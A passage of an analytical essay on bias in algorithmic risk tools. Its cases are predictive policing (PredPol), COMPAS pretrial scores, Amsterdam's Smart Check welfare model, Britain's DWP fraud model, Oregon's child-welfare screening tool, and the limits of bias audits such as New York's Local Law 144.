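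A forecast can be useful even with a low hit rate. Burglary in any one small square is so rare that software could be ten times better than chance and still nearly always miss, and The Markup did not compare the forecasts with random squares. Many victims also never report a crime, so some forecasts counted as wrong may have been right. But the low hit rate limits what equalising the software's errors can fix. If 99.5 per cent of forecasts are wrong in every neighbourhood, there is no gap in error rates to close, and the neighbourhood that gets most of the predicted squares still gets most of the pointless patrols.

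Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year and then dropped the product because of weak results and lack of interest. Captain David Guarino said that officers hardly used it, if at all, and that the money might have been better spent on a summer mentoring programme for young people. Bias does not seem to have been a factor in the decision.

### Why cities stopped

The Los Angeles police gave up PredPol even though a study of its bias had been favourable. In March 2019 the police commission's inspector general summarised that arrest study in a *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*, but could not establish that PredPol reduced crime. Two tracking systems gave very different figures for how long officers had spent in PredPol's boxes, with one recording 3,877 hours in a year in one division and the other 901. The two boxes where officers spent the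 most time in January 2019 both contained police buildings.

The same review covered Operation LASER, which ranked people as "chronic offenders". A person got five points for being in a gang, for example, and one for each "quality police contact" in the past two years. Officers used the list to decide whom to look for, so a person could enter a feedback loop as a neighbourhood could. The department had drafted a bias fix that removed gang membership and police contacts from the scoring, but it scrapped the programme the following month instead. After complaints that the programme unfairly targeted Black and Latino communities, the department's spokesman told Government Technology that the data was "inconsistent".

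PredPol lasted another year. Chief Michel Moore told the commissioners that dropping it would put officers at a disadvantage, according to Courthouse News. In April 2020 he ended it, citing the pandemic's effect on the city's budget. Moore put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars, although the inspector general had found a year earlier that the company was supplying the software free. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition told BuzzFeed News that the real cause was "the community rising up". The budget probably explains the timing, but the department would have been more likely to fund the software if it had solid evidence that it reduced crime and faced no angry campaign against it.

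Santa Cruz, one of the first cities to use PredPol, suspended it in 2017 when Andy Mills became police chief. *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reports that Mills thought officers had used the forecasts "to do purely enforcement", which caused conflict with residents. In June 2020, a month after George Floyd's murder, the politics of race and policing led the city council to make the suspension permanent by voting unanimously for a ban.

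The city's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2020) bans predictive policing and facial recognition, but lets the council approve either if it finds that the technology has scientific support, protects civil rights and "will not perpetuate bias". An ACLU lawyer called the ban "ironclad". PredPol supported it too, and MacDonald was confident that the company's software already met the condition on bias. Both could be sincere, because the ordinance does not define the test for bias. The council could cite the Los Angeles arrest study to bring the software back or the Oakland study to keep it out.

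Chicago's Strategic Subject List scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. In 2013 a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent record, to warn him not to commit any more crimes. The Chicago Sun-Times later found that 85 per cent of the people with the highest scores were Black men. RAND researchers reported in 2016 that people on an early version of the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police shut the list down in 2019. The city's inspector general then criticised it for unreliable scores, poor training and attaching consequences to arrests that had not led to convictions. The official criticism was mostly that the list did not work, though the complaint about arrests also concerned fairness.

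PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and began to sell tools for managing patrols. It offered one Californian city forecasts only in its most expensive package. The company closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the crime-forecasting code. SoundThinking already owned a rival forecasting product, HunchLab, which it had bought in 2018. The digital rights group EFF warned that, through such mergers, a city that buys one tool can end up with a bundle of them.

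### Britain and the European Union

Predictive policing is also widespread in Britain. In *Automated Racism* (2025), Amnesty International UK found that nearly three quarters of the country's police forces had used predictive tools, with 32 forces using them to forecast crime in particular places and 11 to assess individuals. Amnesty argued that the tools reuse records shaped by years of discriminatory stops and searches, and it called for a ban rather than improvements to their data.

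The government is moving the other way. In August 2025 ministers committed an initial £4 million to a map of England and Wales that would use AI to forecast where crime is most likely, with prototypes due by April 2026 and full operation by 2030. They presented it as a way to reduce knife crime and antisocial behaviour. No advance in fairness prompted the plan. If the map learns from police records, it will have the same problem as PredPol.

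Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts about places, so a map like Britain's could be legal in the EU.

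Unlike the Santa Cruz ordinance, the European ban has no exception for software that is free of bias. A vendor whose profiles were equally accurate for every ethnic group would still break the law, because the ban is meant to stop people being treated as suspects before they have done anything. The word "solely" may weaken the ban, though, since a police force can add other evidence to a profile and argue that the ban no longer applies.

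### Whether a fix ever widened use

None of these police forces is known to have expanded its forecasting because someone had made it fairer. Atlanta extended PredPol to the whole city after crime fell by 8 and 9 per cent in two trial zones and rose elsewhere, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. A more rigorous trial of another forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime, which suggests that the fall in Atlanta's trial zones may have been due to chance.

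One reason is that fairness required a larger trade-off here than in facial recognition. A new face-matching algorithm often makes fewer mistakes overall and narrows the gaps between groups, so a vendor can sell both improvements together. Mohler and colleagues could offer equal patrols only with a lower score on the measure that police customers cared about, and PredPol had little commercial reason to sell that. No laboratory could certify the result either, because the parties disagreed about whether the target should be equal patrols, patrols in proportion to crime, or arrests no more skewed than before.

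PredPol tried to answer the objection about bias by saying that leaving out data on race "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations". This was wrong, because the locations of past crimes can act as a proxy for race in a segregated city. The claim may still have reassured some early buyers, years before anyone outside the company had seen which areas its software flagged.

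## Risk scores in courts and welfare offices

PredPol and its critics never agreed on what makes a forecast fair. People have the same disagreement about risk scores in courts and welfare offices, and a short proof shows that better engineering cannot fully settle it. A score can pass one reasonable test of fairness and fail another, and the agency that uses the score often chooses the test.

Testing can still lead a government to abandon a system. Amsterdam spent years removing the bias from a welfare model, tried it on real applicants and gave it up. Britain's benefits department, however, found large disparities in its own model and kept using it.

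### ProPublica against Northpointe

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. COMPAS gives a score from one to ten, and ProPublica counted five or more as high risk. Among defendants who faced no new charges, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as high risk. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Risk Assessments Biased Against African Americans, Study Finds* (2016), COMPAS also wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than it did Black defendants.

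Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, said in its *Response to ProPublica* that it "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. ProPublica had examined how COMPAS rated people who faced no new charges, while Northpointe examined how many of the people rated high risk did face new charges. The rates were 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants, so a high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups.

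The two sides also argued about method. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica accepted that one of its analyses showed lower accuracy, but explained that the analysis included people its reporters could not follow for the full two years. The main disagreement did not depend on such details. About 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants in the data faced new charges, and because of that difference COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides.

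### Why a score cannot pass every test

A group's base rate is the share of its members who go on to do what the score predicts. The score's predictive value is the share of the people it flags who do so. The table uses invented numbers for two groups of 1,000 defendants.

| Group | Reoffend | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Predictive value | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
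| A | 500 | 300 | 200 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| A, with a higher threshold | 500 | 150 | 50 | 75% | 10% | 70% |

In the first two rows, 60 per cent of flagged people in each group reoffend, and the score misses 40 per cent of reoffenders in each. But people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Raising the threshold for group A removes that gap, but then the predictive values differ and the score misses many more reoffenders in A than in B.

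No other choice of numbers would avoid this. Let p be a group's base rate, v the predictive value and m the miss rate. In a group of N people, pN reoffend and the score correctly flags p(1 − m)N of them. Each correct flag comes with (1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same for both groups, only p/(1 − p) can differ. It is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so A's false positive rate is four times as high. Unless the score flags nobody or is wrong about everybody it flags, the false positive rates can match only if v is 1, meaning the score never flags anyone wrongly. Even then, a low-risk rating would be less reliable in the group with the higher base rate unless the score also missed nobody. Therefore, only a perfect score can have the same error rates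 in both groups and also make both kinds of rating equally reliable across them.

Idemia's face-matching algorithm avoided this conflict on the National Physical Laboratory's photographs because it made no errors across a range of thresholds, but nobody predicts human behaviour that accurately. The conflict shrinks as base rates converge, so it is a poor excuse for a large gap between groups with similar base rates. The base rates in the Broward County data are rates of new charges, so if the police charge Black people more readily for the same conduct, that accounts for some of the difference between groups.

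An agency can therefore often find a measure on which its tool passes. Hamilton (2019), a legal scholar and criminologist, analysed the COMPAS dispute as a contest of persuasion and counted the choice of which error and which accuracy measure to use among the strategies. Choosing a measure isn't dishonest in itself. It is reasonable for a judge reading a score to want to know how often such scores are right, and for a defendant who would have come back to court to want to know the chance of being jailed anyway. But calling a tool "fair" leaves out which of these people it is fair to.

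### The case for scoring defendants

Most American courts can require an arrested person to deposit money to go home before trial. A dangerous defendant who is rich can pay, while a harmless one who is poor may lose their job while waiting in jail. Reformers hoped risk scores would let judges release low-risk people without payment and so keep far fewer people in jail.

The best evidence for this hope came from New York City. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on the records of about 750,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. It predicted who would miss a court date, the risk that New York judges were supposed to consider. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1 per cent. In simulations, following the algorithm would have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per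 cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent with no more missed dates. The algorithm could have achieved these gains while reducing racial disparities among those detained.

The records do not show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by comparing strict and lenient judges, whose cases are similar because courts assign them more or less at random. If a lenient judge releases people a strict one would jail, their behaviour gives a clue to how the strict judge's detainees would have behaved. The method is careful, but it simulates a court in which the algorithm decides, whereas judges in real courts receive the score and decide for themselves.

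### What judges did with the scores

Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) studied the effects using more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but they released only a slightly larger share of defendants and gradually returned to their old habits within a few years. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose slightly. After accounting for different trends between regions, Stevenson found that the scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

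In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, economist Alex Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release without payment for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar, moderate risk scores. Fixing bias in the software would not have changed that disparity.

New Jersey is the reformers' better example. In 2017 the state introduced a risk score, all but ended cash bail and set deadlines for trials. From the end of 2015 to the end of 2018, the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by about 44 per cent, although Black people made up 54 per cent of the jail population both before and after the reform. Thousands of people who would have been in jail were at home, many of them Black, so the unchanged percentage is a poor summary of what the reform did for Black defendants. But the state introduced the score alongside the bail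 changes, and detention began falling before the law took effect, so it is hard to isolate the score's effect.

### The reformers who changed their minds

By 2018 many civil rights groups had turned against the scores. More than 100 organisations, led by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, signed a statement saying that courts should end cash bail without adopting risk scores. The groups also set six conditions for places that used the scores anyway, including that a score must never by itself recommend detention and that the defence must be able to challenge it.

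The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had spent years promoting risk scores, withdrew its support in February 2020. It said the tools could no longer be part of the solution because their data reflected structural racism, however good the science was. This objection was broader than a complaint about different error rates for different groups, and retraining the tools on the same arrest records would not have resolved it.

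In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (2020), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, objects to the fairness work itself. He argues that a score turns the results of past policing into facts about individual defendants, and that a fairer score makes those facts look more neutral. Officials can then present detention as a technical problem that experts have fixed. The earlier question was whether the state should jail people for what they might do. The Supreme Court did not allow this for federal defendants judged dangerous until 1987. Green argues that work on fairness takes such detention for granted and helps to legitimise it.

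The politics of bail give the argument some support. California's 2018 law to replace cash bail with risk scores also gave judges wide power to detain people before trial, and some civil liberties groups that had wanted to end cash bail turned against the law for that reason. Yet New Jersey gave its judges a similar power and detained far fewer people. Green shows how a fair score could make detention seem more legitimate, but the number of people detained depends much more on what the law lets judges do with the score. The fairness research didn't settle the debate either, as the Pretrial Justice Institute's reversal shows.

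California's law never took effect. The bail industry forced a referendum, and in November 2020 about 56 per cent of voters rejected the law. Opponents included bail companies, which wanted to protect their profits, and rights groups such as Human Rights Watch, which feared that the scores would entrench racial bias. The state kept cash bail, and many counties that already used the scores continued to do so. A separate 2019 law requires California's pretrial agencies to validate their tools and publish information about the tools' effects on different groups.

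Illinois abolished cash bail in September 2023 without replacing it with a risk score. Prosecutors must ask for detention and argue for it at a hearing. A judge may consult a risk score but may not detain anyone on the score alone. This considerably weakens the reformers' original case for risk scores, since Illinois did not need an algorithm to stop jailing people for being poor.

In 2026 no national rule requires or forbids pretrial scores. New Jersey's law still calls for one, and federal pretrial officers use their own. Politicians now argue more about bail than about algorithms. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to list the places that had largely ended cash bail, so the government could consider withholding federal money from them. Neither the spread of the scores nor the resistance to them has closely followed improvements in their fairness.

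### Amsterdam builds a fair model

A welfare office can build a risk score into how it handles every application, whereas a judge can ignore one without telling anyone. Dutch officials had reason to be careful about building scores in, because an algorithm that profiled parents for childcare benefit fraud had contributed to a scandal in which the state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 people. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Rotterdam had scored welfare recipients without ever running code to test for bias against vulnerable groups.

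In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications. Caseworkers read each application and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city wanted the model to take over the first reading, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find more errors. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

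The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided likely stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The city chose a type of algorithm whose workings staff could follow, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city then had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model:

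| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but against Dutch applicants by the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict between measures. The conflict was unavoidable here because, going by the figures, investigators had judged about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications in this data worth investigating, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch ones.

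Amsterdam chose the second measure, the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. The city reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should bear the same amount of that harm. It considered the fourth measure mostly about efficiency. Concern for applicants is a better reason than most agencies give for their choice of measure.

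In the spring of 2022, staff ran the model on about a year of recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few agencies do. They were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

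The data scientists fixed the bias by reweighting the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. Among applications that had not deserved it, they did the reverse. In the reweighted data, a foreign background was less strongly associated with error, so the model was less likely to rely on facts that correlate with one. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and in the city's internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

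The fix caused problems that the city's chosen measure did not capture. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew considerably, as the proof predicts. The city had also not checked how the model treated parents. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they fared worse after reweighting.

### The pilot

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, told the reporters, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." Nobody else in the cases of police cameras, crime forecasts or risk scores has said so plainly that correcting a system's bias allowed its deployment to go ahead. The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, and once they had corrected it, the project moved on to real applicants. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, gave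 the bias analysis as one of the pilot's advantages.

Some critics still objected after the fix. The Participation Council, 15 people who represent welfare recipients, had persuaded the city to drop age and other variables. But in March 2022 it asked the city to end the whole experiment, arguing that checking everybody was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that it was using past behaviour to judge what people would do next, which he thought nobody could predict. He also warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average but still treat migrant women unfairly. The city went ahead despite the objections from the Council and de Zwart, which concerned harm from the system's use as well as its errors.

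From June to August 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners.

Lighthouse Reports could explain the first problem. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flag about 7 per cent of applicants, so a threshold that suited the training data was too low in practice. Raising it would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one man in ten, a 22 per cent difference would mean that it wrongly flagged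 about 80 men and 98 women. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly 15 per cent of the time.

The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because accounts of it differ. The Pulitzer Center says a caseworker read each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced caseworkers during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

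In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that the pilot was over. He later explained that a pilot that revealed enormous bias would have been very hard to justify and that other parties would have been right to criticise it. De Koning and others wanted another 12 months to refine the model. By the city's rough estimate, it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

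Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, is a serious critic of the decision. The city went back to caseworkers, even though its own test had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. Stopping the biased algorithm spared applicants a new process that had shown no benefit, though it did not give them a fair one. In this pilot, the lack of benefit was reason enough to stop, even if the reversed bias was partly due to chance.

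De Zwart suggested another use for the city's skills: an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Most of the people it correctly selected would be glad to be found, as with the American hospitals' programmes for complex illnesses.

### Britain's benefits model

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model since 2021 to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. In 2024–25 the department paid out 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. When the model rates a request as high risk, an official reviews it before any money goes out.

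For years the public had to rely on the DWP's own assurances about bias. The department told Parliament that its analysis raised no immediate concerns, but did not publish the results (Public Law Project, *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*). The Public Law Project, a legal charity, then used freedom of information law to obtain an 11-page version, which showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality (Computer Weekly, *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). The department promised to publish its analysis after criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee (Public Law Project, *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*).

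The published version, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares how often the model refers each group to an official with how often the official then refuses the advance. The department counts a referral as correct if the advance is refused. In the table, 1 means a group has the same rate as its comparison group, which is people aged 35 to 44, UK nationals or single claimants.

| Group | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral is correct |
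|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | 0.83 | 0.24 |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, though they made up 0.1 per cent of the data.

The department calls it a good sign when both figures are above 1 or both are below 1, because a group with more fraud should get more referrals. The principle is sensible, but it makes a weak test. The result for couples passed because both figures were below 1, even though the model referred couples nearly as often as single people and those referrals were only about a quarter as likely to be correct.

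Whether the model treated nationalities fairly depends on the measure. Its referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as its referrals of UK nationals, which Northpointe would have called fair. But it referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. If about the same share of referrals was wrong in both groups, the model also wrongly referred non-UK nationals at least 2.27 times as often. By Amsterdam's measure, that gap is larger than the one that led the city to reweight Smart Check.

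The DWP acknowledged that the model was not working as well as the department would expect for some age groups, listed non-UK nationals among the groups that needed action, and promised to retrain the model. But it also found "minimal concerns" of discrimination and judged it reasonable to keep the model running in the meantime.

Its strongest arguments are about how little harm a wrong referral does. A legitimate applicant typically waits one extra day. The reviewing official does not know that the model chose the case, and also receives a random sample of low-risk requests, so the referral should not prejudice the decision. The alternative might be to ask everyone for more evidence. A one-day wait is much less of a burden than a surprise visit from an Amsterdam investigator, though it matters to someone with no money for food. The one-day figure also covers only people whom the official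 approved. If officials wrongly refuse some honest applicants, the statistics count those refusals as the model's successes.

The department could not test the model for racial bias. It requires 70 per cent of claimants to answer its equality questions, and too few of the people the model flagged had done so. Amnesty International complained to MPs that the DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). A rule that allowed the model to be used only if its error rates were equal for every group would have stopped it, because the department could not measure those rates by race.

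The benefits look modest. The department says the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as a random sample. But Trendall reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. The department did not say whether these savings covered the model's cost. Other controls prevented much more fraud.

### A second British model

None of this has slowed the department down. In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog that protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed an inquiry into possible discrimination by nationality with "no further action" (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). In September the Public Accounts Committee published a *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) about an assessment of how effective the model is.

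That October an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's answer that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The answer gave no figures on disparities. It may be literally true, because the advances model sends requests to an official for review and not to fraud investigators.

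The department is also extending the technology to more of its work. In December 2024 a minister said the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to choose people for Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). By November 2026 it was testing an AI model to choose people for these reviews, with staff making the final decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* describes documents that show disparities in several of the department's other pilot models.

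The British case therefore counts against the idea that agencies need to fix bias before they can expand their use of models. The department began trials of other models while the disparities in the first remained on record. Its targets for cutting fraud and error by £14.6 billion by 2031 explain the expansion better.

### Oregon's corrected tool

Oregon dropped its tool for screening child abuse reports even though the tool's bias fix worked. Starting in 2018, the state's hotline staff saw two scores for each child in a report. One estimated the chance that officials would remove the child from home within two years if they investigated, and the other estimated the chance of a later investigation if they did not.

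Officials assumed from the start that the records were biased. Oregon's Department of Human Services explained in its 2019 report on the tool that leaving out race would not help, because facts such as the number of earlier child welfare reports can stand in for race. The department instead set a separate threshold for each racial group. NIST's scientists had discounted that idea for face matching, but child welfare records already contain each child's race. The table gives error rates before and after the correction.

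| Group | False positives before | False positives after | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 15% | 21% | 36% | 29% |
| Hispanic children | 19% | 21% | 29% | 27% |
| Native American children | 34% | 27% | 24% | 30% |
| All children | 17% | 21% | 33% | 29% |

The department measured fairness by the most unequal ratio of error rates between any two groups, where 1 means the rates are equal. The correction raised this ratio from 0.43 to 0.76 and reduced accuracy in predicting removals only from 81 to 79 per cent, which is an excellent result by most standards.

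The effect on families is less clear. The tool had given Black children fewer false positives than any other group, so evening out the errors meant wrongly rating more Black children as high risk. It also meant missing fewer Black children whom officials later removed. People will judge this trade-off differently depending on whether they think the hotline mainly rescues children or mainly breaks up Black families. The tool also predicted the agency's own decisions to remove children, so equal errors in those predictions do not show that the agency removes the right children.

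In May 2022 the department told staff that it would stop using the tool by the end of June. A few weeks earlier, the Associated Press had reported on a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Researchers had found that the Allegheny tool would have recommended investigating two thirds of Black children, compared with about half of all other children. After the report, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon contacted the department about racial bias. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, report that the email to staff presented the change as a way to reduce disparities, but that a spokesman would not say which disparities had influenced the decision.

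The same spokesman told a local newspaper that the decision was unconnected to the news coverage and that racially biased results were not the reason for it, according to Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use* (2022). The state was moving to a method in which staff assess the facts of each family, and that method could not use a score based on statewide data. This explanation is plausible, since the department had chosen the new process in 2021, but the timing suggests that the publicity did not help the tool. Whatever the reason, the state dropped the tool despite a successful bias fix.

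### Who could say no

Amsterdam's model and the DWP's both showed disparities in live use, but only Amsterdam stopped using its model. One difference is that Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, was a pilot, so it would end unless a politician decided to continue it. Groot Wassink would have had to defend that decision to a council that included critics. The DWP's model was already part of the service and would continue by default. The department ran the model and also decided whether its disparities were acceptable. MPs and a watchdog could ask questions, but the department did not need their approval to keep using it.

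The people the models scored had little power in either place. Amsterdam's Participation Council won changes to the design but could not stop the pilot. In Britain, an applicant would find it hard even to complain, because officials do not know which requests the model has referred.

The two agencies also judged their models against different baselines. Smart Check had to outperform caseworkers and failed, while the DWP's model had to outperform a random sample, which almost any competent model would do. If Smart Check had halved the number of needless investigations, de Koning might well have got his 12 months despite the reversed bias.

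The live pilot mattered in Amsterdam because the model had already passed its bias test on older applications. Without the pilot, the city would have had good grounds, on paper, to use the model on everyone. Oregon assessed its correction on historical reports, which can't show how hotline staff respond to a score. The DWP has plenty of live data and a control group, but it never said in advance how large a disparity would make it switch the model off.

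Publishing test results helped less than campaigners might hope. Amsterdam gave reporters its code and ran their tests on its data, but most of that scrutiny came after the city had decided to stop. Oregon published its error rates in 2019 and kept using the tool for more than two years afterwards. The DWP released its figures only under pressure, and they have not changed what it does. Published results seem to matter mainly when the person who reads them can end the project or will be held responsible for letting it continue.

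## Whether a bias audit can serve as permission to deploy

In Amsterdam, passing a bias test qualified Smart Check for a pilot but not for permanent use. Other organisations treat a bias audit as if it were enough to permit deployment.

### Audit, certificate and licence

Suppose a company uses software to choose which job applicants to interview. An audit produces a finding, for example that the software selected 50 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. A certificate states whether the finding meets a standard. If the standard requires the women's rate to be at least four fifths of the men's, the software just passes. A licence permits use of the software. It specifies who may use the software, for what, for how long and under what conditions, and it gives somebody the power to withdraw the licence.

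Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of a particular system against stated expectations, made in order to hold someone accountable. Nothing in this definition gives the auditor authority to approve the system. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a "criterion audit", which checks a system against fixed requirements, such as those of a hiring law. A system that passes has earned something like a certificate, but its value depends on who wrote the requirements. If they mostly concern paperwork, so does the certificate. (Virginia's facial recognition statute combined an accuracy standard with a list of permitted purposes, so it was partly a certificate and partly a licence.)

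An audit can come to serve as a licence without anyone deciding that it should. Researchers might report that a system makes more errors for some groups than for others, and legislators might respond with a bill that bars the software until it passes the researchers' test. A vendor's software then passes, and the vendor advertises the result. When a police chief later asks whether the force may use the software, the test is the only evidence anyone has collected, and anyone who wants to refuse has to raise an objection that the bill doesn't cover.

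### A warning from the auditors

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), including Joy Buolamwini, noted that several proposed laws would make audits such as *Gender Shades*, along with NIST's benchmarks, conditions for accrediting face software. Some of them had exposed bias in the software through such audits, but they objected that these audits cannot certify that a product is safe to deploy.

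To show why, they built a new test from pictures of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. In October 2019 they ran it on software from Microsoft, Amazon and a smaller company, Clarifai. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best-served and worst-served groups.

| Company | Guessing sex | Guessing age | Naming the celebrity |
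|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 | 3.90 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 | 6.71 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 | 10.50 |

Darker-skinned women got the worst results in every cell. Earlier audits had publicly tested how well Microsoft's and Amazon's software guessed people's sex, and both companies then released new versions. Nobody had audited Clarifai. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks on which outsiders test them.

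That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Nobody had measured the age gaps before, so they might have been shrinking too. Clarifai, which had never faced an audit, had a smaller age gap than the two companies that had. Guessing age is also harder than guessing sex. Amazon's software came within eight years of the right age only 58 per cent of the time but got sex right 99.75 per cent of the time, so there was much more room for a gap on age. And the lighter-skinned women in the pictures were 32 on average while the darker-skinned men were 41, so some of the gap may come from the ages of the celebrities. Still, the table shows that a tiny gap on one task doesn't mean a company's software treats everyone alike.

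Audits can also make a dubious task look respectable. Software that guesses a person's sex may harm transgender people even when it gives the answer its makers consider correct, and a smaller error gap doesn't prevent that harm. Publicizing an audit can also lead companies to restrict access to their software. After *Gender Shades*, IBM removed facial recognition from its publicly available software, and Kairos put its product behind an expensive paywall after the follow-up audit. Both steps kept some developers from using flawed products, but they also made it harder for outsiders to test software that large customers might still be using.

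Raji and colleagues conclude that audits can "stall or halt deployment" but cannot justify it by themselves. This is mostly right, because a system has to meet several conditions before a police force should use it. Failing one can be enough to reject the system, but a system that passes a bias audit still has to meet the others. Even so, a failed audit should not always rule out deployment. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too, and a model with a smaller bias than theirs might have been an improvement. An agency that wants to deploy a system despite a bad result should have to show that the alternative is worse.

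### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit in the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

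impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

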